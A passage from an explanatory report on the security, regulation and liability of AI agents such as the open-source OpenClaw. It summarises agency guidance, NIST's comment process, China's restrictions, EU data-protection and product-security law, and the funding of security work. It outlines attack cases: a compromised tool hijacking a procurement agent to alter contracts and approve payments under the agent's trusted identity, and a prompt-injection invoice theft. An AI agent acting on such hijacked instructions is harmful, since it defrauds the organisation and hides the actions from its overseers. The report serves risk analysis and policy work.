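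- **Accountability:** long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an outcome.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the same access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the actions are recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

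The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

The agencies divide the work by stage. They address their design advice mainly to developers, their development advice to developers and vendors, and their advice on deploying and running agents to vendors and operators. (By "operators" they mean roughly what this report calls deployers.) Several recommendations bear directly on responsibility:

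- Designers or operators, and not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.
- An agent should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.
- An organisation's policies should name who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

This supports both the operator argument and the argument for safer defaults. The guidance is not legally binding, and it has no separate section for registries, services that issue tokens, or people who run an agent at home.

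Nora's original arrangement fails the test because one agent could read, send and delete all her work mail. Her later arrangement comes much closer to passing, but client messages may still be sensitive. Under a strict reading of the test, the agent might keep little more than the calendar and the weekly code summary.

The agencies give no threshold for "low-risk", so each firm has to set its own. Their caution makes sense for a ministry or a power company, but a small firm that follows their advice literally would give up most of what people use OpenClaw for. I suspect many small firms will ignore it.

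### What NIST has gathered

The United States has so far asked for comments on AI agents and published them, but has not set rules for agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January and received substantive comments from over 80 organisations and individuals.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-5, reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. They thought that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

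This summarizes opinions, many from companies with products to sell. Identity companies, for instance, asked for agents to have their own verifiable identities. Vendors may be right, but agreement among them is weak evidence that a control works.

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Trade associations generally wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. One of them, ACT, warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small developers. The same concern applies to volunteer projects.

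Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a voluntary standard would remain voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. If an American client sued Nora's firm, the client's lawyer could ask why the firm had ignored a published standard. This is a prediction, but it gives deployers a reason to read non-binding guidance.

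### China's restrictions

China acted earlier and more directly, restricting government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from using OpenClaw in March 2026. The authorities cited risks such as data leaks and unauthorised deletions. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw.

The restrictions apply to deployers, not to the code. Such a ban can keep an agent off a bank's office computers without waiting for the maintainers to change a default, but it doesn't protect a small private firm like Nora's.

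### The invoice leak under European law

Suppose Nora's firm is in Ireland and some of the stolen invoices show the names, addresses and bank details of self-employed clients. Three EU laws could matter, and they treat the parties very differently.

**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the first duties on the firm, which is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its clients' data. The firm must take security measures appropriate to the risk and have a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. If Nora signed up for the model with a personal account, the firm may have no such contract with the model company.

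The theft is a personal data breach. The firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the clients if the risk to them is high. Stolen bank details make fraud possible, so the firm would be unwise not to disclose the theft.

A firm has a weak defence if it says it did not know about the agent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a data controller cannot escape liability merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. Although a theft does not by itself prove that the firm's security was inadequate, the firm has to show that it was adequate. That would be difficult if an employee could connect the whole mailbox to an outside program without anyone noticing.

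**Product security.** The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its duties begin in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's main duties, including secure defaults and the handling of vulnerabilities |

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027, the law will also require commercial manufacturers to ship products with a secure default configuration, except for some tailor-made business products.

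The OpenClaw Foundation will probably have lighter duties, because it seems to fit the Act's separate category of "open-source software steward". This category covers organisations, other than manufacturers, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The foundation calls itself a steward, and companies use OpenClaw in production. Its description of itself doesn't decide its legal status, though, and it could count as a manufacturer if it began to sell the software.

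A steward must have a documented cyber security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and incidents. It does not have to meet the full product requirements, and the Act exempts it from administrative fines. The article that sets out these duties applies from December 2027.

A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would have the full duties of a manufacturer, including checking the open-source components it uses and reporting any vulnerability it finds in them to their maintainers. An open registry does not become a supplier under the Act just by hosting free software, and the Act generally does not cover a hobbyist who gives a skill away.

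The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. OpenClaw's definition is narrower because it excludes prompt injection that crosses no boundary. A regulator could therefore treat the invoice theft as exploiting a vulnerability, even though the maintainers would close a report of it. How regulators will apply the Act's definition to prompt injection is still unclear.

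The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It would offer little remedy for this leak. Only individuals can claim, so the firm could not recover its losses. The self-employed clients could not claim for a loss of privacy alone, or for the loss of data they used for professional purposes.

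Suppose instead that a defect made the agent wipe Nora's family photos. She might have a claim, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exception probably protects a volunteer, and perhaps the foundation. A company that sold her a small computer with OpenClaw already installed could not rely on the exception, even if the defect was in the open-source part.

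Nora's employer has the clearest legal duties in the invoice leak, though it had the least to do with choosing the software. It could not pass much of the cost to the maintainers, and any claim against the model or mail company would depend largely on its contracts with them.

### Who pays for the work

In early 2026, OpenClaw called itself "a labor of love." It had no bug bounty and no money to pay for security reports, so it asked people to help by sending fixes. Most of its maintainers had day jobs.

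The foundation has since hired staff. Its summer announcement on OpenClaw's website lists six engineers and four people in operations. None has a security title, though security may well be part of the engineers' work. The University of Michigan was the foundation's largest donor, and the foundation also thanks OpenAI and two companies, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company.

Other companies mostly contribute people and services:

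- **Tencent** provides full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and a direct line to its own security team for sharing vulnerabilities.
- **Red Hat**, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a team on the project that includes a core maintainer. Red Hat joined the foundation as a founding member and wants to make OpenClaw fit for business use.
- **Nvidia** contributed engineering time and security expertise.
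- **OpenAI** supplies model use and a code-scanning tool, and employs Steinberger.
- **Microsoft and GitHub** helped through a GitHub fund for securing open-source projects.

These companies have reason to pay because several build products on OpenClaw. They also have reason to favour features that their business customers need, such as audit logs and separate identities for staff. Safer defaults for home users have no obvious sponsor. The announcement gives no figure for security spending, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is enough.

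Funded audits do part of the work of securing the ecosystem. Trail of Bits wrote in June that more than 30 projects had joined Patch the Planet, the programme behind OpenClaw's audit. In the first week its engineers submitted 64 pull requests, 37 of which the projects had already merged. They argue that finding bugs has become easy, and that the hard part is confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch that maintainers will accept. A company that donates only a scanner may therefore give volunteers more work.

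Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers established open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Enrolled projects get the results without waiting for human review. Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and brand-new projects do not usually qualify. These limits are sensible for a scarce resource, but they leave out many young agent tools, whose code may have had no outside review.

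Connectors have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) describes the protocol's move to a Linux Foundation fund co-founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the fund's supporters. These companies pay to maintain the shared standard, which more than 10,000 public MCP servers already used at the time of the donation. The security of each server still depends on its own developer, who may be a large company or one person working in their spare time.
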